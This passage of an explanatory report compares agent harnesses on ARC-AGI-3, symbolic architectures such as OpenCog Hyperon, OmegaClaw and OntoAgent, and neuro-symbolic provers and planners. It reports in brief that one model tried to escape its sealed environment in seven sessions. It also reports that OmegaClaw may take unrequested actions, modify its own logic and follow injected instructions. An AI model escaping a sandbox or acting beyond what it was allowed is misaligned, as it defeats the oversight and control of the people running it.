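Part of the difference may come from the tools. The simple loop had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about equally from those two harnesses, as one would expect if better tools were responsible. But tools can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, scored 22.6 per cent on the easier questions when it had to plan first, clearly less than with three roles and the same tools.

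The structured designs also recovered from errors more often. On the harder questions, Starace found that attempts with at least one failed tool call still ended in a correct answer 38 per cent of the time in the simple loop, 57 per cent with three roles and 51 per cent with a plan first, averaged across models. The structured designs also used far fewer tool calls, 8.8 and 6.4 per attempt against 22.0. Perhaps the rater catches mistakes, or the agent can return to a written plan after a failed step, but Starace didn't test either explanation, and the difference in tools makes this comparison uncertain as well. Starace also ran all five models with their reasoning mode off. A model that reasons before it acts might catch more of its own errors and gain less from a separate rater.

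On the harder questions, Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, showed the largest gap, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points.

In all these designs the planner, actor and rater are the same language model with different instructions. The program determines when the model plans, acts and reviews, so it provides some inference control. But it contains no rules about the subject of the questions, and the rater's verdict is as fallible as any other output of the model. If such a harness improves results, that is evidence that organising the model's work helps, but it is little evidence about whether logic or stored facts should do part of that work.

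### What the harness remembers

The largest gap between two harnesses is on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive puzzles on which GPT-6 Astra's score depended so much on the harness. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it needs, compared with people playing for the first time.

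OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, although it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of this failure to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Before each move, Sol had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and gave it a summary of the older material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

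OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but the foundation behind the benchmark later measured an even larger effect itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on games that are not public. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning state between requests and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra with six settings for how much it reasons:

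| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, came from different settings, but the gap is still about 36 points at maximum effort. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter.

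These figures make it hard to separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because the benefit of extra reasoning depended on what the program stored. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points to its score in the Standard harness but hardly changed it with the adapter. The model also mattered greatly, since Sol had scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness less than two months before Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

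The adapter improved Astra's results by keeping the model's earlier reasoning instead of discarding it. It added no symbolic rules, facts about the games, solver or instructions for winning, so the gain is not evidence for symbolic rules. The preserved reasoning is opaque to outsiders, including ARC Prize. The Standard harness stores memory as notes that people can read, which makes it easier to inspect, but Astra did much worse with it on this benchmark.

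Newer models still show this gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent in the Standard harness. The ranking of models can also change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2 per cent, but its score of 97.72 per cent in ARC Prize's *Results* is below that of GPT-6.2.

### Programs that the model writes

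Astra produced the symbols that appear in its play. Its notes recorded each game in a compressed notation, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) saw this as vindication of his nearly decade-long campaign for symbolic models of the world, but added that the key question was how robust the ability is. The network that wrote the notes, rather than an inference engine, has to interpret them at the next move, and nothing guarantees that it will do so correctly.

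A program that a computer actually runs is a stronger case. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness around such programs:

1. The model writes its theory of the game as a program, which predicts the next screen from the current screen, an action and the program's own memory.
2. The harness replays every recorded move. The program passes only if its predictions match all of them, and any mismatch goes back to the model as a counterexample.
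3. A search procedure looks for a winning sequence of actions inside the program, without spending real moves.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent on the public games in Claude Code and 99.2 per cent in Schema. It could already run code and keep notes in Claude Code, so those abilities don't explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The score fell from 72.9 per cent with the complete system to 58.8 per cent when the model had to describe its theory in prose instead of code. In one level, which required fitting pieces together without overlap, the model took 1,219 actions using prose and 279 using code.

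Removing the check during play lowered the score the most, to 52.4 per cent. A program can match every past move and still be wrong about the next one. In one game, the agent assumed it could use a refuelling station repeatedly, but each station worked only once. Without the check, it continued with its plan for 42 actions after the first failed prediction and ran out of energy. Schema would have stopped the plan at that first failure.

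Schema is the best evidence among these experiments that explicit, testable structure improves an agent. But people wrote only its general procedures for checking and searching, while the model wrote all the game-specific rules. Sutton's objection to building in human knowledge therefore has little force against Schema, and much more against harnesses that people design around one game. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Tufa Labs, which won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize in June 2026 with a small open model that writes Python, told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools had made its agent worse.

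Some models now build much of this structure without being told to. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes an experiment in which the developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 an ordinary Claude Code environment, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened. His prompt didn't mention simulators or search. Over 25 public games, the model wrote 269 programs totalling nearly 12,700 lines. It wrote a program to read the screen for every game, a search function for 23 and a working simulator for nine.

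Opus 5 scored 96.2 per cent in this set-up, against 30.2 per cent in ARC Prize's official test. The gap somewhat overstates the harness's effect, because Berman used the public games, which seem to be easier. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the leaderboard. In Berman's set-up, Sol reached 73.7 per cent with about three times as many actions as Opus 5. It also tried to escape its sealed environment in seven of the 25 sessions, while Opus 5 never did. Both models used the same harness, so this difference in behaviour came from the models.

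Opus 5 had taken over designing the programs, but the computer still ran them outside the network. This fits both the expectation that stronger models will take over the work of hand-built structure and Marcus's claim that exact computation does an important part of an agent's work. It gives less support to any particular design for that structure. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, cites research in which an agent kept its history in an external log and retrieved only the relevant pieces. That agent scored similarly to Schema, which used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many tokens.

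Contest entries that run on modest hardware support the same conclusion. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write and test programs and store confirmed rules in files. They scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles. Frieder attributes this score to a combination of many choices, including further training and compressing the model to fit the machine, rather than to any single component.

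### A solver without a neural network

All of these experiments keep a language model at the centre, so they can't show what symbolic methods achieve without one. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It works on ARC-AGI-2, in which each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so nobody can write the answers into the program in advance.

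AlexNot looks for a program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It favors programs that are short and reproduce the examples accurately, on the principle that a compact description has probably captured the rule. It uses an evolutionary search, which varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness guide the search. People can read every step of the reasoning, and the system keeps a range of possible answers with their probabilities.

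The program solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The three best entries in the 2025 contest had scored 24.03, 16.53 and 12.64 per cent on its private puzzles, according to ARC Prize, and Case and Danger put AlexNot's cost at less than one five-thousandth of theirs. This is an achievement for a method that many researchers had dismissed. But the 2025 scores are no longer a high standard. GPT-6.2 has reached 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25 per cent. The benchmark also suits AlexNot unusually well, because a short program can express each hidden rule exactly. Few everyday tasks have such exact rules. The refund policy, for example, does not define "faulty".

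Case and Danger, who don't propose a return to purely symbolic AI, combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. The combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24.03 per cent, so AlexNot apparently solved some puzzles that NVARC missed. AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware, so adding it to a slower solver takes little extra time. It would help a model that already solves 19 puzzles out of 20 only if it could solve some of the few that remain, and Case and Danger's experiment with NVARC doesn't test that.

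## How does an architecture built around symbolic knowledge use a language model?

OpenCog Hyperon starts with a store of explicit knowledge, whereas harnesses like Claude Code and Schema start with a language model and add programs to it. Goertzel and his collaborators are building Hyperon as an almost complete rewrite of an older system, OpenCog, and have since looked for a role for the language model. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which language models are useful but peripheral. In 2026 the same circle of developers released OmegaClaw, the first Hyperon agent that ordinary people can easily chat with, and gave the language model a much more central role.

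### A shared graph of facts, goals and programs

Hyperon's central component is the Atomspace, a graph that all the other components read from and write to. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. In the Atomspace, a link can join any number of nodes and can also point to another link, so the system can store statements about statements, such as "the customer believes that the grinder is faulty". Nodes and links are both called atoms, and both can carry labels, numbers or types. The graph holds facts, goals and the procedures for pursuing them.

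The procedures are in MeTTa, a programming language that the team created for Hyperon. A MeTTa program searches the graph for atoms that fit a pattern with blanks in it, fills in the blanks and produces a result. In one example from Goertzel and colleagues, the graph contains the facts that Fritz croaks and that Fritz eats flies. It also contains two rules: anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog, and frogs are green. Asked whether Fritz is green, MeTTa goes through these steps:

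1. It finds the rule about green things and replaces "Fritz is green" with "Fritz is a frog".
2. It finds the rule about frogs and replaces this with "Fritz croaks and Fritz eats flies".
3. It finds both facts in the graph and returns "True".

If the question is about Sam, and the graph has no facts about Sam's diet or voice, MeTTa returns the two open conditions instead of "False", so missing facts aren't treated as false. MeTTa can also run the same rules with the name left blank, and then it finds Fritz.

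MeTTa programs are atoms in the graph, so one program can search, analyse or rewrite another, or rewrite itself. Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, gave this as a reason for not using an existing language. Rules written in Python would be outside the graph, where Hyperon couldn't reason about them.

People can read the graph but may still not understand it. Adam Vandervorst, another developer, showed that renaming the symbols in a simple definition of "the next number" can make it look like a statement about making money. MeTTa can also call outside code, from basic arithmetic to an entire neural network, through a wrapper that appears in the graph as a single atom. Queries can't access the code inside the wrapper, so a language model attached this way remains as opaque as before.

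In the main design for a mind built on Hyperon, several processes work on the graph at once. One spreads importance values between connected atoms, and the atoms above a threshold make up working memory. Other processes look for patterns, form new concepts, evolve small programs or draw logical conclusions. Another chooses actions that seem likely to achieve the current goals. When one process can't make progress, it can pass its partial result to another through the graph. The team calls this cooperation "cognitive synergy" and considers it essential for general intelligence.

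Hyperon is supposed to learn most of the content of its graph, whereas Cyc's developers entered knowledge by hand. This partly answers Sutton's objection to hand-built knowledge. Goertzel recalled in a talk that even as a young man he thought it absurd to enter manually all the knowledge a mind needs. But Potapov named two main obstacles. The graph has to grow until it holds at least as much information as language models take in, and the system has to avoid the brittleness of earlier symbolic systems. By 2023 the team had tested a prototype of the storage system with 300 million atoms on five servers. They called its response times encouraging but gave no figures, and the test didn't cover reasoning.

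### The language model in the 2023 plan

Goertzel and colleagues wrote that language models were "far from the core" of Hyperon. They described several possible roles for the model, which could handle language, serve as one of several long-term memories, or suggest reactions and plans for other components to work with. One option was a "neural lobe", a wrapper that makes a neural network look like another part of the Atomspace. Hyperon would send a query as a pattern, the wrapper would translate the pattern into an English question, and the answer would come back as atoms.

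Potapov used chess to explain why he didn't want the language model at the centre. A language model asked to play a game could pass the moves to MuZero, a specialised game-playing program. But if the user wants it to checkmate with the rook, the language model can interpret the request but has no representation of the board, and MuZero, which has one, can't take the request as input. Potapov concluded that a general system needs a representation of the situation that all its parts share, and a decision process that uses it.

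This is a good argument for a shared representation, but it doesn't establish what should build it. A model that can write a simulator of an unfamiliar game, as the models in Schema did, could also write a program that represents a chess board and includes the user's condition about the rook.

The 2023 plan also divided the work on university-level science problems. The language model would contribute common sense and help translate English into logic, a logic engine would reason, and an algebra program would do the calculations. The team gave formal reasoning to the logic engine because they thought language models were bad at it. For example, GPT-4 failed when asked to find every sequence of more than two primes in which each number is 10 more than the last. (The only one is 3, 13, 23, because one of any three such numbers is divisible by 3.) Language models now prove theorems that had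 been open for decades, so this reason for dividing the work has largely disappeared. The logic engine would still have the advantage that people can inspect its steps.

Other researchers gave language models a similar supporting role. *Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (Oltramari, 2023) proposed a system around ACT-R, a long-established cognitive architecture. Neural networks would supply its perception, a separate inference engine would add facts to its memory, and ACT-R's own rules would choose each step. For example, one rule might be that a mechanic should check the spark plugs if a car has power but won't start and its compression and fuel system are fine. In the robot system of *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), an agent built in Soar coordinates everything and calls a language model to translate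 a person's words into symbols, turn symbols back into words, and provide general knowledge.

### One inference with numbers

Most everyday knowledge is uncertain, so an inference engine for general intelligence has to reason from uncertain premises as well as true ones. Hyperon's developers have worked mainly with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a logic they developed. OmegaClaw also uses Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), developed by Pei Wang, who worked with Goertzel on a predecessor of OpenCog.

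NAL gives each statement two numbers between 0 and 1. The frequency f is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The confidence c depends on how much evidence there is. If w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part in favour, then in the usual version of the logic:

f = w⁺ / w and c = w / (w + 1)

One favourable observation gives (1.0, 0.5), and nine give (1.0, 0.9). The confidence never reaches 1, because later evidence could always change the picture.

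Suppose the online shop uses NAL to decide whether the customer's coffee grinder is faulty. It has two premises:

- This grinder only hums: (1.0, 0.9).
- Appliances that only hum are faulty: (0.9, 0.9).

NAL's rule for deduction multiplies the numbers:

f = f₁ · f₂ = 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9

c = f₁ · f₂ · c₁ · c₂ = 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

The conclusion is "this grinder is faulty" with the values (0.9, 0.729). A confidence of 0.729 corresponds to about 2.7 observations, compared with nine for each premise. Adding another step with a premise of (0.9, 0.9) would lower the result to (0.81, 0.53). In NAL, confidence therefore falls as a chain of deductions gets longer, which is sensible when the rules are only usually true.

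Now suppose the shop has no repair records, so the agent gets the second premise, a general rule, from a language model. The model generates both the sentence and its numbers (0.9, 0.9), and the engine does the same calculation as before, returning (0.9, 0.729). If the model had generated (0.9, 0.5), the conclusion would have been (0.9, 0.405). The model's second number is a guess, but it can decide whether a customer gets a refund. A shop that pays refunds only when the confidence is above 0.7 would pay in the first case but not in the second, even though the evidence is the same and the engine's arithmetic is correct in both.

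Repeating the guess can make this worse. NAL has another rule, called revision, that pools evidence from independent sources. If two repair shops each report (0.9, 0.9), their evidence adds up to 18 observations and the confidence rises to 18/19, or about 0.95. That is reasonable for separate shops, but a language model asked twice might give the same guess twice. To prevent double counting, NAL records the evidence behind each statement and does not pool statements whose records overlap. This helps only if the surrounding program labels both guesses as coming from the same model.

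A designer could set an upper limit, say 0.5, on the confidence of anything the model supplies. The shop's agent would then pass the grinder to staff instead of paying. But the limit would also apply to subjects on which the model is very reliable, and somebody has to choose its value.

PLN also gives each statement a strength and a confidence, but it treats the strength as a probability and accounts for how common each category is. Suppose 90 per cent of A are B, and 90 per cent of B are C. NAL's deduction rule gives a frequency of 0.81 for "A are C". PLN's standard rule starts with this figure and adds an estimate for the tenth of A that isn't B. If 10 per cent of all things are B and 20 per cent are C, then about 12 per cent of the things outside B are C, so the result is about 82 per cent. This rule uses more of the available statistics, but if a language model supplies the premises,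 the model must also estimate how common B and C are.

### OmegaClaw puts the model in charge

OmegaClaw began when Goertzel challenged his colleague Patrick Hammer to make a better version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in MeTTa. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*, the project's code page, describes a core of about 200 lines of MeTTa. The core is easy to inspect, but it is only part of the program. MeTTa makes up 15.9 per cent of the code and Python 75.7 per cent, and the language model comes from an outside provider, by default Anthropic.

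*Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the AI company Fetch.ai, explains how the agent runs:

1. The program writes a prompt that includes a list of available skills, up to 30,000 characters of recent history and up to 50,000 characters of results from earlier actions.
2. The language model chooses one or more skills. These include searching the web, running commands on the computer, storing memories and calling the NAL or PLN engine.
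3. The program carries out the choice and includes the results in the next prompt.

After a message from a person, the agent can continue for 50 turns before it goes idle. It then wakes up every ten minutes for another turn, so it can return to unfinished work without a new request. Its memory has three tiers: a working memory, a long-term store and the Atomspace.

The guide describes the two logic engines as "orchestrated by the LLM". This reverses the 2023 plan, in which explicit knowledge and reasoning would direct the language model as a specialised module. In OmegaClaw, the model determines when to use formal reasoning and what queries to send, and the engines are among its listed skills. It can also answer a question or run a command without using either engine. In 2023, Potapov criticised the agents of the time as ad hoc programs wrapped around a language model and called integration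 through prompts shallow. OmegaClaw also works through prompts, although its control loop is written in a language that the agent can read and modify.

ASI Alliance advertises "auditable proof trails" for the agent's reasoning, but warns in a disclaimer on the same page that the language models' outputs are "inherently non-deterministic" and that the agent may take actions its user neither requested nor expected. The agent can delete files, send messages and change its own skills, memory and operating logic. It may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which it follows instructions that somebody has hidden in a web page or document. ASI Alliance advises users to run OmegaClaw in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible.

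The promise and the warning can both be true because they apply to different parts of the system. If the agent uses NAL to judge the grinder, a proof trail can show the two premises, the rule and the result of 0.729, but not why the model wrote 0.9 for a premise. A decision that the model made without the engine has no proof. If an attacker gets a false premise into the agent's memory, the engine could produce a valid proof of a false conclusion.

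Some of the risks concern security rather than logic. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* warns that anyone who joins the agent's public chat channel while it is unattended gets full access to the agent and to whatever it is allowed to do on the computer. ASI Alliance describes a password that lets the agent recognise its owner in the channel. This protects against direct orders from strangers, but not against instructions hidden in the material the agent reads.

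In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel acknowledges that OmegaClaw still lacks much of Hyperon. He describes it as ordinary language models with a "thin but real" layer of symbolic memory and reasoning, and says it doesn't yet have sophisticated inference control or creative ways of forming concepts. He plans to add more over the next year or longer. The 2023 paper called inference control the biggest challenge for PLN. In OmegaClaw, the language model handles much of it by choosing which inferences to request.

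Goertzel's evidence for the agent's abilities comes mainly from one conversation with an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick. Max had prompted him to write a mathematical paper about when honesty is the best policy for an intelligent agent, and he produced it with the help of several language models. Max first told him that it couldn't open his link to the paper, and didn't discover that it could until he pressed the point. After reading the paper, Max objected that the main result assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty, and supported this objection with an earlier audit of its own beliefs. Goertzel agreed and added a new theorem.

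The conversation shows that the agent can connect an abstract argument with records of its own past, but the language model, long-term memory and continuous loop might have been enough for this without the symbolic layer. Testing that would require running the same model with the same memory and loop but without the logic engines, much as METR compared Claude Code with a minimal harness. Goertzel reports no such comparison and no benchmark scores, only a stronger sense of "a there there" than he gets from an ordinary chatbot.

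He also says in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself to follow the new theory. In the last message he quotes on the subject, Max said it had built and validated several pieces of code for this, but that they weren't yet running in its main loop.

### A symbolic interpreter that asks for new words

OntoAgent, a cognitive architecture from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is closer to what Hyperon's designers had in mind in 2023. It interprets sentences with a symbolic program and uses a language model to extend the program's vocabulary. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (2026), Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues want to reduce the labor of encoding knowledge by hand, which held back Cyc and similar projects.

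OntoAgent has an ontology, a structured catalogue of about 9,000 concepts with an average of 16 properties each. Concepts inherit properties from the more general concepts above them, so a new kind of device has the properties of devices. A lexicon connects about 30,000 English word senses to these concepts. The entry for "bake", for example, lists the thing somebody bakes as a baked good. If "strudel" isn't in the lexicon, the interpreter can already infer from "He baked a strudel for dessert" that a strudel is a baked good.

 

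Nirenburg and colleagues tested the method on a nine-sentence instruction for replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. The interpreter analysed the text as far as it could, flagged six unknown words and two missing senses of known words, and produced only a vague reading of "power panel". Claude 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, then worked with the partial analysis, the ontology, the lexicon and 1,780 validated examples of sentence meanings.

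The word "holder" shows how an entry comes about:

1. In "Insert the fuse into the holder", the holder is the destination of an insertion, so it must be a physical object or a place.
2. The ontology has no concept called "holder". Similar words, such as "receptacle", "socket" and "clip", lead to the concepts for containers, electrical sockets and fasteners.
3. "Container" fits the sentence well enough, so there is no need for a new concept. The new entry describes a holder as a container used for holding.
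4. A validation step confirms that the concept exists, that containers can have this property and that nothing conflicts with what containers inherit.

"Power panel" needed more work. The interpreter had interpreted it as a construction board somehow related to energy. The ontology treats such boards as parts of buildings, but this one was on a ship. The model therefore proposed a new concept: a device with a door and circuit breakers, whose purpose is to distribute electricity.

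The experiment produced nine lexicon entries and two new concepts, all of which passed validation. Validation only tests whether an entry is consistent with the ontology, so an incorrect entry can pass. The instruction mentions a fuse and no circuit breakers, but the new entry for "fuse" uses the existing concept of a circuit breaker, and the concept of a power panel lists circuit breakers among its parts. A blown fuse has to be replaced, while a circuit breaker can be reset, so an agent that relied on this concept might look for a switch that isn't there. Validation did not catch this error because a circuit breaker is a physical object and devices can have physical objects as parts.

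It is also unclear how independent the validation was. Nirenburg and colleagues state that the language model handled every step of acquiring the new entries, including inherently symbolic steps such as checking a property against inherited constraints. They describe their step-by-step account as a reconstruction after the fact, which may not match what the model computed. They hope to turn these steps into ordinary programs that people can inspect and test.

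The experiment was a first test of whether the method works at all. It didn't measure accuracy on a larger set of texts, or compare the method's time and cost with those of entering the same knowledge by hand. Ship maintenance also has a concrete vocabulary, and the method may do worse with abstract or metaphorical language.

Even so, OntoAgent limits the model's influence in a way that OmegaClaw doesn't. The interpreter determines when it needs a new entry, and a person can review that entry before the system relies on it. If the reviewer notices the circuit breaker in the power panel, one correction fixes it for every later text, but otherwise the interpreter will repeat the mistake whenever it processes a text about a power panel.

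## Who chooses the next step of reasoning?

In OmegaClaw, the logic engines determine how to calculate each inference, while the language model chooses which inferences to request. Any system that reasons has to do both. A rule of inference is sound if it never leads from true statements to a false one, so a chain of sound steps is as reliable as the statements it starts from. But soundness doesn't determine which step to take next, and most sound steps are useless. For example, a program can validly conclude "the grinder only hums or the moon is made of cheese" from "the grinder only hums". It could keep adding such alternatives forever without getting closer to a decision about the refund.

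### Too many valid steps

Suppose a proof needs 10 steps and the rules allow 20 options at each step. That gives 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10 trillion. A computer that tests a million sequences per second would need almost four months to try them all. For a 20-step proof, it would need more than three trillion years. This growth is called a combinatorial explosion. Faster computers help very little, because each additional step multiplies the work by 20.

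A guide that picks the three most promising steps at each stage leaves only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, which the same computer could test in a fraction of a second. But the guide may drop a step that the proof needs. If it keeps the right step 95 per cent of the time at each stage, it keeps all ten in only about 60 per cent of cases. In the other 40 per cent, the program would miss the proof. A guide that is often wrong can still be useful, because the program still checks every suggested step against the rules and so wouldn't accept a false proof.

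Symbolic AI had good rules early on, but people had to write the guidance for choosing the next step by hand, and it covered only the situations they had thought of. Cyc's developers switched off their general theorem prover because it kept timing out, and Hyperon's developers called inference control, the problem of choosing which step to take, the biggest challenge for their main logic. A language model can guide this choice without hand-written advice. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so if the text is a partial proof, those probabilities can rank the next steps.

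### A guide for a geometry engine

Geometry offers even more possible next steps, because a proof may depend on a point or line that isn't in the original figure, and there are infinitely many points to add. Programs have tried to choose them since 1959, mostly with hand-written templates. For example, if two segments OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, one template extends AO beyond O by its own length.

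*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a program that replaces these templates with a language model. In one simple example, AlphaGeometry proves that if the sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are equal too.

1. A symbolic engine starts from the given facts and derives everything it can, using geometric rules and algebra. This takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.
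2. The engine runs out of new conclusions without reaching the goal.
3. The language model reads the problem and suggests one new point: D, the midpoint of BC.
4. The engine resumes with the new point. BD and DC are equal, so the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, and their angles at B and C must match.

If the engine gets stuck again, the model generates another point. A problem from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, needed three added points. AlphaGeometry keeps up to 512 partial constructions in parallel, uses the model to generate 32 ways to continue each one, and stops after 16 rounds. Because the number it keeps is fixed, the work grows steadily with each round instead of multiplying.

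The model learned to suggest points without seeing any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and let the engine derive conclusions from them. For each conclusion, a program traced which facts the proof had used. Sometimes the proof relied on a point that the conclusion didn't involve, and that point became an example of a useful point to add. Removing duplicates left 100 million proofs, about 9 million of which contained such a point.

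They tested AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 onwards:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, writing proofs in English | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written advice | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The last four rows use the same engine, so the differences between them come from the guide. GPT-4 added only one problem to the engine's 14, while AlphaGeometry's much smaller model, with 151 million weights, added 11. Without training on the engine's own deductions, the smaller model's score fell from 25 to 21, which suggests that a good guide has to be trained on what the engine can deduce by itself. The engine also mattered, since adding algebra to its geometric rules had raised its score from 7 to 14.

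The model's best suggestions were usually good enough. When Trinh and colleagues kept only 8 partial constructions instead of 512, AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems. On an easier and more varied set of 231 problems, the learned guide had a smaller advantage, with AlphaGeometry solving 98.7 per cent and the engine with hand-written advice solving 92.2 per cent.

Wu's method turns a figure into polynomial equations and is guaranteed to settle all 30 problems if given unlimited time and memory. It settled ten within the limit of 48 hours per problem. AlphaGeometry has no such guarantee, but it solved more than twice as many.

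### From geometry to the rest of mathematics

AlphaGeometry's language could express only 75 per cent of the olympiad's geometry problems (not those on inequalities and combinatorics), and nothing from other subjects. Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof, used Lean, a language that can express definitions, theorems and proofs from most of mathematics. Lean also checks each proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from what came before.

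AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, a learning method previously used to master chess and Go. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the system searches over possible proof steps in Lean and tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. The model is trained on every proof that Lean verifies, so it gets better at choosing steps for harder problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

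People had written too few Lean proofs to train such a system, so DeepMind had another language model translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. This produced 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). A bad translation did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting statement.

For the 2024 olympiad, people translated the six problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of the geometry program, solved a fourth in 19 seconds. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, but the systems took up to three days on some problems. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, using its own variations of the problems.

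In AlphaGeometry, the engine made every deduction and needed the model only when it got stuck. In the later AlphaProof, the model suggested the deductions, and Lean tested them during the search.

### Plans that go back for correction

Plans resemble proofs in that each action must be possible when it occurs, and the last one must reach the goal. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models could neither make reliable plans nor check them, but were good at suggesting candidates. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a complete plan and a set of checkers tests it. If the plan fails, a control program sends back the errors and prompts the model to try again. The loop ends when all the checkers for hard requirements accept the plan or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

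The best-known results come from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 three kinds of task. It had to stack coloured blocks in a given order, deliver packages by truck and plane, and do the blocks task again with misleading names, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". They then took 50 problems of each kind that GPT-4 had failed and let a plan checker called VAL return errors to it for up to 15 rounds.

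| Task | Correct on first attempt | Failed problems later solved | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 34.3% | 41 of 50 | 3.68 |
| Deliveries | 14% | 35 of 50 | 3.31 |
| Blocks with misleading names | 4.3% | 5 of 50 | 7.0 |

Kambhampati and colleagues later described the first result as an improvement to 82 per cent, but that figure covers only problems GPT-4 had failed. If the sample was typical, GPT-4 would solve about 88 per cent of the blocks problems, counting both first attempts and corrections. For comparison, 78 per cent of 50 people solved one such problem on their own.

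The misleading names don't affect an ordinary planning program, because the rules of the task are unchanged. GPT-4 did far worse with them, even with VAL's help. VAL tested GPT-4's plans just as strictly in both versions, so GPT-4's suggestions must have been worse, and a checker can't make a search succeed if the model rarely proposes anything close to a solution.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM-Modulo on more everyday problems, allowing up to ten rounds. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4 to 40 per cent for planning trips through several cities, from 56.1 to 83.3 per cent for finding a meeting time, and from 8.3 to 23.9 per cent for making detailed travel plans with flights, meals and hotels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained less on the multi-city trips, rising from 39.4 to 47 per cent.

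In the meeting task, a smaller model did consistently worse when the checker reported only that a time didn't work than when it also explained why. Naming one error worked about as well as listing them all. Asking for several proposals at each round helped the same model even more, raising its success rate after ten rounds from 61.6 to 87.4 per cent. The checker's explanations therefore steered the search a little, but the model still had to find the next candidate.

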